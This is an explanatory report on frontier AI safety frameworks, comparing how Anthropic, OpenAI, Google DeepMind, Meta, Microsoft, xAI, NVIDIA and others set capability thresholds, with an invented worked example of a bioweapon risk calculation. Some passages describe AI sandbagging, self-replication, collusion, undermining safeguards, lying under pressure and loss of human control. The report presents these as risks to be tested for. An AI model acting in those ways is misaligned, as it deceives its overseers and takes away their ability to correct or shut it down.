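# Frontier AI safety frameworks: how AI developers define capability levels that trigger stronger safeguards

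## What a safety framework is and how the practice began

A company that trains AI models might promise to take two precautions if one of its models becomes able to talk a person with no special training through building a chemical or biological weapon. It would release that model only in a form from which even a determined user could not extract the help, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. Until it could do both, it would neither release the model nor keep a copy. This kind of promise is usually called an if-then commitment. The example comes from the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023.

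A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which a developer makes such commitments for its most capable models. "Frontier" means, roughly, the best general-purpose systems of the day. Developers write these policies themselves and give them different names. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

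A framework normally starts from threat models, each a specific account of who could use a model to cause which harm, and how. In Karnofsky's example, few people have the expertise to build such a weapon, and a model that could stand in for an expert adviser would make that expertise available to anyone who wanted it. From the threat model, the developer derives a capability threshold, which describes the level of ability at which a model without added safeguards could contribute to severe harm. Karnofsky's attacker has a college education but no deep expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model reaches his threshold if its advice gives that attacker, say, a better than 10 percent chance of success. The rest of the framework covers the tests that show how close a model is to the threshold, the safeguards that must be ready when it reaches it, and who makes the decisions. METR's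 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself as the most common threat models. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and it keeps the fullest public record of these policies.

### What the tests measure and the safeguards protect

Karnofsky's threshold depends on uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with a stated baseline, such as a search engine and textbooks. In the Carnegie Endowment paper's ideal experiment, researchers would tell determined, reasonably talented novices to produce and release a weapon, give only some of them the model, and compare the two groups. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers could set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless stand-in for the weapon. Such tests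 are slow and expensive, and most of the testing Karnofsky saw in 2024 used question sets much easier than the real task. An easy test is informative mainly when the model fails it. A model that can't answer the biology questions probably can't replace a biologist, but answering them all doesn't establish whether a model is dangerous.

A model can also look weaker than it is. Better prompting, further training or access to tools may bring out an ability that a quick test missed, and a thief or a skilled customer could later use the same methods. Drawing out a model's full ability during testing is called elicitation. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI committed to testing versions of its models that had no safeguards and that it had trained further for the particular misuse. Tests sometimes overstate ability too, since a model may have memorised similar tasks.

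A framework needs two kinds of safeguards. Deployment safeguards stop customers from misusing the model, and security safeguards stop anyone from stealing its weights, the numbers that training produces. Security safeguards are needed because anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of both kinds of protection. Karnofsky left open whether the benefits of publishing could sometimes justify the risk.

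For security, several developers borrow a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Its five levels, SL1 to SL5, follow the strength of the attacker that the defences should stop:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers looking for an easy target
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders
- SL4: the routine operations of the most capable state agencies
- SL5: those agencies' top-priority operations

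Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) equates the company's highest security level with roughly the top of RAND's scale, and describes a setup in which people generally cannot access the model weights, even with a colleague's approval.

Some developers use a safety case to show that their safeguards are good enough. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The idea is older than AI, and nuclear operators also write safety cases. Its main effect is to put the burden of proof on the developer, who has to argue that the system is safe even if nobody has found a problem. At the second of its three stricter deployment levels, Google DeepMind planned to use a safety case to set a target for how well its safeguards must resist abuse. It planned to hold back release until a red team, a group that deliberately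 attacks the safeguards, had confirmed that they met the target.

### Why developers chose conditional promises

*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which METR published under its earlier name, ARC Evals, argues for an approach between two simpler options. Developers could have stopped building more capable models altogether, or they could have judged each model as it came along.

METR was writing both for people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and for people who thought it too early to worry. A conditional promise offers something to both groups, because development stops if dangerous capabilities appear and continues if they don't. METR added in brackets that the evaluations must be accurate enough, and much depends on that condition. Karnofsky made the same argument a year later, writing that people who expect the danger soon should expect strong safeguards soon, while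 sceptics should expect companies to need to do little beyond some testing. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay defending the idea, complained more bluntly that the campaign for a pause had no coherent policy position, whereas an RSP let a lab scale up only when its evaluation results allowed it.

This seems a better reason to sign such a promise than to expect companies to keep it. Both camps can agree while no model is near the threshold, because each expects to be proved right. Once a model reaches it, the sceptics face a burden they never expected and have a strong reason to renegotiate the terms.

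The main argument against judging each model as it comes is that a company may have no safeguards ready when a dangerous model arrives. Dangerous abilities could emerge quickly, and good security or reliable refusals can take years to build. A written threshold gives the company's teams something to plan towards. The Carnegie Endowment paper quotes Anthropic as saying that its security, trust and safety, red-teaming and interpretability teams had to step up hiring sharply to have a reasonable chance of finishing the next level of safeguards before the models that needed them arrived. Unlike a private judgement, a written promise also gives outsiders something to check.

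METR asked for five things in such a policy. A developer should state its limits (which observations would show that further scaling is unsafe), the protections it needs, and how it will test for early warnings. It should also say how others can verify that it follows the policy, and how it will respond if a model passes the limits before the protections are ready, including whether it is prepared to pause. METR thought that a model able to automate AI research, and so quickly create extreme dangers, could require protections that nobody yet knew how to build, and that a policy might then commit the developer to pause indefinitely.

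The most awkward objection is that careful companies would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. METR's answer was an escape clause that let a developer carry on if it believed that the risks from other companies' scaling were unacceptably high and had exhausted every other way of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe, which would be embarrassing. Karnofsky suggested a less demanding version, in which a company may stop adhering if someone outside the commitments is close to building a more capable model.

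METR also worried about tests that miss real dangers and tests that constantly raise false alarms. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could ever fully rule out a dangerous ability, and thought the method was a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents. Neither expected voluntary promises to be enough. In October 2023, METR rewrote a paragraph because readers feared that METR was offering RSPs as a substitute for regulation. In September 2024, Karnofsky guessed that the practices might be mature enough to regulate in two years or so. The first law, California's requirement that frontier developers publish a framework, took effect a little sooner than that, on 1 January 2026, according to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025).

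### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic went first, publishing its RSP on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's proposal appeared. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* highlights the commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's ability to scale exceeds its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The RSP arranges those procedures in numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens.

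OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a policy that it labelled a beta. Under the policy, OpenAI would grade each model from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy. It would do this before and after adding safeguards. It would deploy only models that scored medium or below after safeguards were added, and keep developing only those that scored high or below. OpenAI also created a Safety Advisory Group to help its leadership and board with these decisions. It admitted that its risk levels were speculative.

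Google DeepMind's first version, from May 2024, was the most tentative. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning. If a model reached the warning level before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The company had not yet said which safeguards went with which threshold, so it still had to decide a fair amount case by case.

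A few days later the practice spread beyond these three. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, the UAE's G42 and China's Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and in the extreme case the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. The commitments were voluntary, and companies could define a threshold by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had crossed it. Nvidia, Magic,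 MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025), bringing the total to twenty.

The deadline seems to have partly worked. METR had compared three policies in August 2024, and by March 2025 it counted twelve, all from Seoul signatories. It found the same twelve in December. Of the remaining eight companies, IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included nothing from 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

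Twelve still seems to be the right figure, though nobody appears to have published a full recount since. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) kept it in its March 2026 revision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), a graded comparison of nine companies, found no published framework at Zhipu (now Z.ai), or at Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, two large Chinese developers that had not signed in Seoul.

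### What the twelve policies contain

METR also checked each policy for nine elements, in March and again in December 2025.

| Element | Policies with it, March 2025 | Policies with it, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
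| Full elicitation in testing | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | 12 |

Every company has a process for changing its policy, but a third set no condition under which they would halt development. By METR's reading, the policies of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia have no capability thresholds, so they lack the "if" in Karnofsky's example. Only the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contain all nine elements.

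These counts include both firm and soft clauses. Meta wrote that it would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and no safeguard could reduce the risk, which is much firmer than Google DeepMind's original offer of a hold or additional protocols. The texts also change quickly. METR's December count used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and by July 2026 METR's index listed version 3.4, the ninth since 2023. That same month, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. METR had counted all four among the eight companies with a condition for halting development.

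## Capability thresholds and other ways to draw the line

The policies that METR says have capability thresholds draw the line in different ways. Some describe an ability, others describe a disaster, and one company for a time set maximum test scores. This choice determines what evidence a company needs before it must act and how early it can get that evidence.

Amazon's February 2025 *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets a typical capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches it if its expert-level, interactive instruction would help a non-expert materially more than public research and existing tools do, and would enable them to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. The threshold specifies an actor (a non-expert), a task (producing and deploying the weapon), a baseline (public research and existing tools) and a degree of help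 (material). Amazon's cyber threshold has the same four parts, but the actor has roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations, and the task is to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.

A capability threshold leaves out how many people would try to misuse the model, how many would die if one of them succeeded, and how well the safeguards would work. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes capability levels as a proxy for risk. The proxy is reliable only while conditions outside the model stay roughly as they were when the company set the threshold.

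The more common complaint is that thresholds are loosely worded. Pistillo collects criticisms that reasonable observers could disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" means, and cites British government guidance that several people with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold. Amazon's wording would probably fail that test, because the company says a controlled trial can measure uplift but it doesn't say how large a difference would count as material.

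Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes capability levels from low to critical. For CBRN weapons, a model is rated medium if it gives an expert some help with a known threat, high if it gives meaningful uplift to someone with, say, a science degree, and critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. Microsoft keeps the thresholds qualitative because it wants flexibility while the science of risk assessment is young. That is a fair reason, but it leaves Microsoft to decide what "meaningful" means when a model's release is pending.

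Companies agree more on how to word a threshold than on how much help a model must give to meet it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that companies use slight variations of the same core test, which is whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

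The table sets the capability threshold beside four other kinds of line.

| Kind of line | What it measures | When a developer can first apply it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | What a model without safeguards can do or help someone do | Once a version of the model is good enough to test thoroughly | Vague wording, weak elicitation, changes in the world outside the model |
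| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of harm | At any time in principle, but a useful estimate needs test results and facts about attackers | The estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten or more |
| Outcome or scenario threshold | Whether the model would contribute to a named disaster | The disaster can be named before training, but judging the contribution takes tests | Nobody thought of the scenario, or "contribute" is open to argument |
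| Benchmark-score threshold | The result on a fixed set of questions or tasks | During training, on each saved version | Memorised answers, or a test that doesn't track the danger |
| Training-compute threshold | The number of operations used in training | Before training starts | Better methods reach the same ability with less computing |

### From an attack to a threshold

A developer derives a capability threshold by working backwards from the harm. It lists the steps an attacker must complete, finds the one that currently stops most attackers, and sets the threshold at the point where a model would remove that obstacle. Google DeepMind takes a similar approach, defining each threshold as the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow one of the main foreseeable paths to severe harm.

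xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a version the company has since replaced, gave a concrete list of steps for biological and chemical weapons. They ran from planning, through getting around supply-chain controls and acquiring or producing the agent, to the laboratory methods for handling pathogens. xAI drew up the list with specialists at the biosecurity group SecureBio, RAND and elsewhere. It used the list to decide which topics its filters should block, but the same list could place a threshold.

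The next step is to find the bottleneck, the hardest part of an attack to complete. Microsoft identifies technical bottlenecks for each risk and uses them to rule out some scenarios early, because a model that can't get an attacker past the bottleneck probably doesn't need the more resource-intensive tests. Help with an easy step matters much less, even if the model's answers look alarming.

### A worked example

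Every number in this example is invented. Suppose ten people a year, none of them trained biologists, seriously try to make and release a biological weapon. Each has to complete four steps.

| Step | Chance of success without the model |
|---|---|
| Planning | 50% |
| Getting materials | 40% |
| Laboratory work | 1% |
| Release | 50% |

If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.1 percent. If each success kills 1,000 people, the expected toll without the model is 10 × 0.001 × 1,000, or 10 deaths a year.

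A model that made everyone's planning perfect would double the overall chance of success to 0.2 percent and add 10 expected deaths, while one that raised success in the laboratory from 1 to 50 percent would raise the overall chance to 5 percent and add 490. Because laboratory work is the bottleneck, the threshold should be based on how much a model helps with it.

To find out where exactly, the company needs a limit on risk. Say that it will accept at most 100 added deaths a year. The expected harm that a model adds is

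added harm = attempts per year × (chance with the model − chance without it) × deaths per success.

If the added harm is set to 100, the overall chance of success with the model is 1.1 percent. The other three steps together have a 10 percent chance of success, so the chance of completing the laboratory work must be 11 percent. The company can now define the capability threshold as the point at which a model raises a novice's chance of completing the laboratory work from 1 percent to 11 percent.

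Drawing the line at the bottleneck also makes it much easier to test. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need roughly 930 people per group to tell 1.1 percent from 0.1 percent over the whole attack. They would need only about 90 per group to tell 11 percent from 1 percent in the laboratory.

The line is very sensitive to the other inputs. The next table shows where it falls when each of them changes by a factor of ten, one at a time.

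| Changed input | Overall chance at the limit | Laboratory success at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 11% |
| 100 people try each year | 0.2% | 2% |
| Each success kills 10,000 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1 person tries each year | 10.1% | Out of reach |
| Laboratory success without the model is already 10% | 2% | 20% |

With one attempt a year, even perfect laboratory help gives only a 10 percent overall chance of success, so help with this step alone can never reach the limit. The model that raises laboratory success to 50 percent is far over the limit with ten attempts a year, but with one attempt it adds 49 deaths and stays under, even though its test results are the same in both cases. A company would have to know the number of serious attempts to within a factor of ten, and it's hard to see how it could. The model might also increase that number, since people who would have been put off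 by the laboratory work might now try.

### Using risk to set the line

A risk threshold is the limit itself, like the 100 added deaths in the example. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they state directly how much risk is too much, but harder to evaluate reliably. It therefore recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. It would give risk estimates a more direct role if they became more reliable.

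One objection is that if nobody can estimate the risk well enough to decide about a particular model, it seems odd to trust the same estimate to set the threshold for every model.

Uncertainty remains when a company makes the estimate earlier, to set the threshold, but it probably causes fewer problems there because the company can work slowly, with outside experts, before a product launch depends on the answer. A rough estimate can also reveal a badly misplaced threshold. In the example, a threshold at a 10 percent overall chance of success, the figure Karnofsky used for illustration, would permit 990 added deaths a year, almost ten times the limit. A company that skips the estimate still guesses about attackers and casualties, but hides the guess in a word such as "material".

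A company that dislikes the resulting line can lower its estimate of the number of attackers, and nobody can prove the estimate wrong. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate body to define how much risk is acceptable. Letting regulators set that limit would take the decision away from the company, but the estimates would still need an outside check.

Existing law only partly defines a risk threshold. California's act sets the severity of a catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. It gives no figure for probability, requiring only a "foreseeable and material risk", so two companies could apply it to the same model and reach different conclusions.

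Companies have been slow to publish their own quantitative thresholds. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute complained that even the newer, fuller frameworks sometimes lacked them, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) still described the industry's thresholds as largely qualitative or capability-based.

### Test scores and hazard scores

xAI has come closest to a framework that runs on test scores, though it no longer has one. In its draft of February 2025, xAI (2025) put a threshold of "X% (e.g. 15%)" on a test of practical virology, beside an average of 22.1 percent for expert virologists, and left the real figure for later. By December, xAI had settled on two other numbers. It would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a public test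 of whether models lie under pressure.

Neither number measured capability. The limit on restricted questions tested whether the model refused, so a model with an expert's knowledge of virology could pass by refusing often enough. Even as a test of safeguards, 1 in 20 is hard to interpret. If each attempt independently had a 5 percent chance of getting an answer, a user who asked twenty times would have about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one. But if the model always answered only the same few questions, asking again wouldn't help, and the danger would depend on which questions it answered.

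The honesty limit drew sharper criticism. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. That seems right, since a model could tell few lies on MASK and still be dangerous. It's also not clear why lying almost half the time should be acceptable. Scores on a public test are easy to check, but even a precise score gives false reassurance if the test measures the wrong thing.

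xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, contains neither limit. The company now estimates the probability and severity of harm for each risk, and then decides whether the risk is acceptable by reviewing its risk tiers and adding a safety margin. This has the form of a risk threshold, but xAI publishes neither the tiers nor the acceptable level.

The change matters most for cyberattacks. In December, xAI reported that outside assessments rated its models below a human professional in offensive cyber ability, and it relied on basic refusals. Six months later, xAI wrote that frontier models connected to suitable tools could already give attackers meaningful uplift. Under a framework like Microsoft's, a similar finding about one of the developer's own models could place that model at the "high" level. xAI describes its tests and filters but names no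 level that a model would have reached.

NVIDIA also uses numbers, but to decide who has to approve a model. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which has applied since August 2025, and notes that NVIDIA was not developing frontier models. The company scores each model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three becomes the overall score. A frontier model scores 5 because it has a wide variety of undefined capabilities. An independent committee must approve a model that scores 5, and the head of the business unit must approve one that scores 4.

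A more detailed assessment then scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

Frequency runs from 1 to 4. Each of the other terms runs from 0.5 to 2, and a higher number always means more risk, so a hazard that is hard to detect scores higher. A safeguard lowers the score by reducing one of the terms. In the paper's template for disinformation, blocking toxic prompts, limiting the rate of use and watermarking the output bring the risk score from 49 to 5. The published scale can't produce a 49, as the nearest possible values are 48 and 64.

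The formula has a more serious flaw for extreme risks. It has no term for the number of people harmed, so a permanent, sudden harm to one person can score as high as the same harm to a million. "High" frequency also counts for only four times as much as "very low", although real probabilities can differ by a factor of thousands. Simkin and colleagues put little weight on the exact quantity and use the scores mainly to compare models and types of risk. The scores may be useful for that, but they are not close to an estimate of expected deaths.

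### Outcomes and scenarios

Meta announced its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its policy, on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome, works out threat scenarios that could cause it, and then identifies the abilities a model would need to help with each scenario. One outcome is the spread of known medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skills. In one of its scenarios, a small group gains enough scientific ability to succeed at complex laboratory procedures. The enabling abilities include graduate-level knowledge and skill at summarising technical material for non-experts.

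A model reaches Meta's high level if releasing it could substantially contribute to any threat scenario. It reaches the critical level if continuing to develop it could make such a contribution, or if its release would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned form of release. Meta calls these levels risk thresholds, but "scenario thresholds" describes them better because they don't specify a probability or a number of casualties.

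METR found that the first version of Meta's framework defined thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. Read strictly, this meant a model might never reach the threshold if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous one. The newer wording, "substantially contribute", mostly fixes this problem.

Meta's framework covers an outcome only if it meets four criteria. Meta must be able to trace a plausible causal path to the outcome, the harm must be catastrophic, existing tools without general-purpose AI must be unable to produce the outcome as described, and the effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Harms that build up gradually can therefore fall outside the framework, and Meta leaves those to its other safety processes.

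Meta argues that outcomes are more stable than capabilities, which change as the technology does. This is partly right, since a mass poisoning will still be a disaster in ten years, whatever models can do by then. But Meta can't observe the disaster in advance, so it still has to test for the abilities that would enable it, which brings back much of the difficulty of writing a capability threshold. Meta also withholds the full steps of its scenarios and the complete list of abilities while it weighs transparency against security. That is understandable for weapons, but it means outsiders can't tell where the line is.

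The approach works better for loss of control, where people can no longer direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Nobody can list all the catastrophes that might follow, so Meta treats the failure of a control as the outcome. One such failure is losing the ability to judge a model's safety before release, for instance because tests consistently fail to predict how it behaves in use. A company could notice this before anyone was hurt. Microsoft added loss of control to its list in February 2026 but has not yet set a threshold for it.

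The main Chinese framework also covers factors beyond the model. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published version 1.0 in 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) explains that the framework's method combines the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the enabling capability, so the same model could be acceptable in one setting and unacceptable in another. The laboratory used the method to assess seven areas of risk, including strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the assessment to version 1.5 in February.

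The framework has red lines, which mark intolerable thresholds, and yellow lines, which are alert thresholds set below the red lines to give early warning. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had proposed the yellow line as a complement to policies like Anthropic's. Under that proposal, a model would need only basic testing until it crossed the yellow line, and more rigorous assurance after that.

China's large developers have promised less. Seventeen of them signed voluntary commitments in 2024 to define "realistic safety risk baselines", according to Pistillo, but that wording leaves open where the baselines should be. Concordia AI has begun to track models itself. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported in August 2026 that Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

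### Compute as a first filter

A company knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before the run starts, so a compute threshold can apply earlier than any test, but it is also the crudest way to draw the line. Pistillo cites DeepSeek-V3, which purportedly beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several benchmarks and, according to its developer, cost only $5.576 million to train. If developers can reach the same ability with less and less compute, a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models. Simkin and colleagues consider NVIDIA's mix of use, capability and autonomy a better proxy for risk than compute, but acknowledge that such a simple method has reliability problems.

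Compute is more useful for deciding which models to examine. Microsoft starts with every model that falls under the frontier rules of laws such as the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. It adds any model it has fine-tuned with more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If Microsoft doesn't know how much compute another company used to train the original, it sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations.

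Microsoft then runs general benchmarks in areas such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. It chooses only tests on which the best models typically score below 70 percent, because a test that every strong model passes can't distinguish between them. If a model shows frontier ability, Microsoft assesses it more deeply and uses the capability descriptions to assign its level. Microsoft may also consider how much the model adds to what existing tools, including openly available models, offer.

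Microsoft sensibly uses compute and benchmarks to choose which models need a deeper assessment, since both are easy to measure but are poor measures of danger. Fine-tuning is a weakness of this approach, because a small amount of training on the right biological data might add a dangerous skill while using far less than a third of the original compute. Microsoft partly addresses this by repeating the deeper assessment when significant fine-tuning of a deployed model might affect a tracked capability.

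The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, also asks signatories to define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and lets them add risk estimates or a model's propensities. The tiers must be measurable, and there must always be at least one that the model has not reached.

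## Thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds, and their lists of dangers overlap heavily. They differ more on the details that decide whether a model crosses a threshold, namely what kind of attacker the model would have to help, what damage would have to follow, and what the attacker could have done without the model.

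The thresholds below come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July; version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. OpenAI's text is the oldest, and Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was working on a replacement. Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels (CCLs) for severe harm and tracked capability levels (TCLs) for significant but not severe harm.

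| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons of catastrophic potential | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | CCL: gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale". TCL: gives the same actors uplift that creates a material risk of less than severe attacks |
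| Novel biological and chemical weapons | Replaces "scarce human expertise", so that a well-resourced team could design and use a new weapon | Critical: enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or makes a regulated or novel biological threat without human help | No separate level |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: attacks many well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or carries out new kinds of attack, without human guidance | CCL: gives enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale |
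| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | CCL, exploratory: can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" where the stakes are high |
| Misaligned behaviour | Is "highly relied on", has access to sensitive assets, and could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely | No High or Critical level | TCL: has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company "cannot rule out" a serious loss of human control |

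All three companies also have thresholds for automated AI research. OpenAI's High threshold is met by a model that helps every researcher as much as a mid-career engineer assisting them would, and its Critical threshold by a model that can improve itself recursively.

OpenAI separates its levels by the kind of danger. High is for abilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical is for abilities that could open an unprecedented route to such harm. Google DeepMind separates its levels by the size of the harm. Anthropic sets one threshold for each type of risk, and treats known and novel weapons as separate types.

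### Which dangers get a threshold

OpenAI decides whether a danger belongs among its "Tracked Categories" before it writes any thresholds. The risk must meet five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model would lead to severe harm.
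- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale or cost with, for example, the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI credits Meta's first framework with part of this list, and four of the criteria closely match the ones Meta uses now. The fifth, "measurable", is useful because a threshold that nobody can test doesn't help much. But it also excludes dangers that meet the other four criteria and are hard to measure.

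OpenAI puts some of those dangers in a second group, called Research Categories, which have no High or Critical level. The five categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (performing worse on a safety test than in real use), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. Google DeepMind includes nuclear and radiological weapons in both of its CBRN thresholds, but Anthropic leaves them out of its two weapons rows.

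Anthropic's RSP has no comparable entry test. Anthropic says the policy covers the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and promises to explain its criteria for choosing threat models in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

### Who the model would help

Anthropic and OpenAI describe beginners in almost the same way. Anthropic gives someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example, and OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. Google DeepMind describes attackers by their resources instead of their training. A lone virologist with little money would count as a low-resourced actor under Google DeepMind's framework but not as a novice under OpenAI's.

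This matters for a model that mainly helps experts. Suppose it saves a trained biologist months of work on a known pathogen. That help wouldn't meet OpenAI's High threshold, because the biologist isn't a novice, or its Critical threshold, because the pathogen isn't new. Anthropic's two rows leave the same gap. Google DeepMind's CCL could cover the case if the biologist has modest resources and the expected harm is large enough. A company could defend the gap by arguing that trained biologists are few and rarely want to kill people, but they also start much closer to success than novices do.

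The beginner's task differs too. Anthropic's threshold covers making or obtaining a weapon and then deploying it, while OpenAI's High covers only creating a known threat. A model that could teach someone to make a weapon but not to spread it would reach High but, on a strict reading, not Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI's version is probably easier to test because it leaves out deployment, which is a difficult step.

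Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. To design, test and spread a new agent, such a team would normally have to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds in all. A model reaches the threshold if it can take that specialist's place. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop something comparable to a new agent in Class A, the most dangerous group on the list kept by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A model that only made the world's best specialists more capable could therefore reach Critical without reaching Anthropic's threshold, because it couldn't stand in for a specialist on a team that lacked one.

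A model also reaches Critical if, when connected to the right equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis process for a "regulated or novel" biological threat without human intervention. Because "regulated" threats include known pathogens, a model that cannot invent new ones could still reach OpenAI's highest level.

Google DeepMind has no separate threshold for novel weapons. Its CBRN level could cover a new agent that a "medium resourced" group could make, but a team like the one in Anthropic's policy may have too many resources to fit that description. Google DeepMind doesn't explain where the upper limit is.

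### How much harm counts

OpenAI is the only one of the three to put numbers on severe harm in its main framework. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". For novel weapons, it adds that the consequences would be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Google DeepMind gives no figure for either "severe" or "significant".

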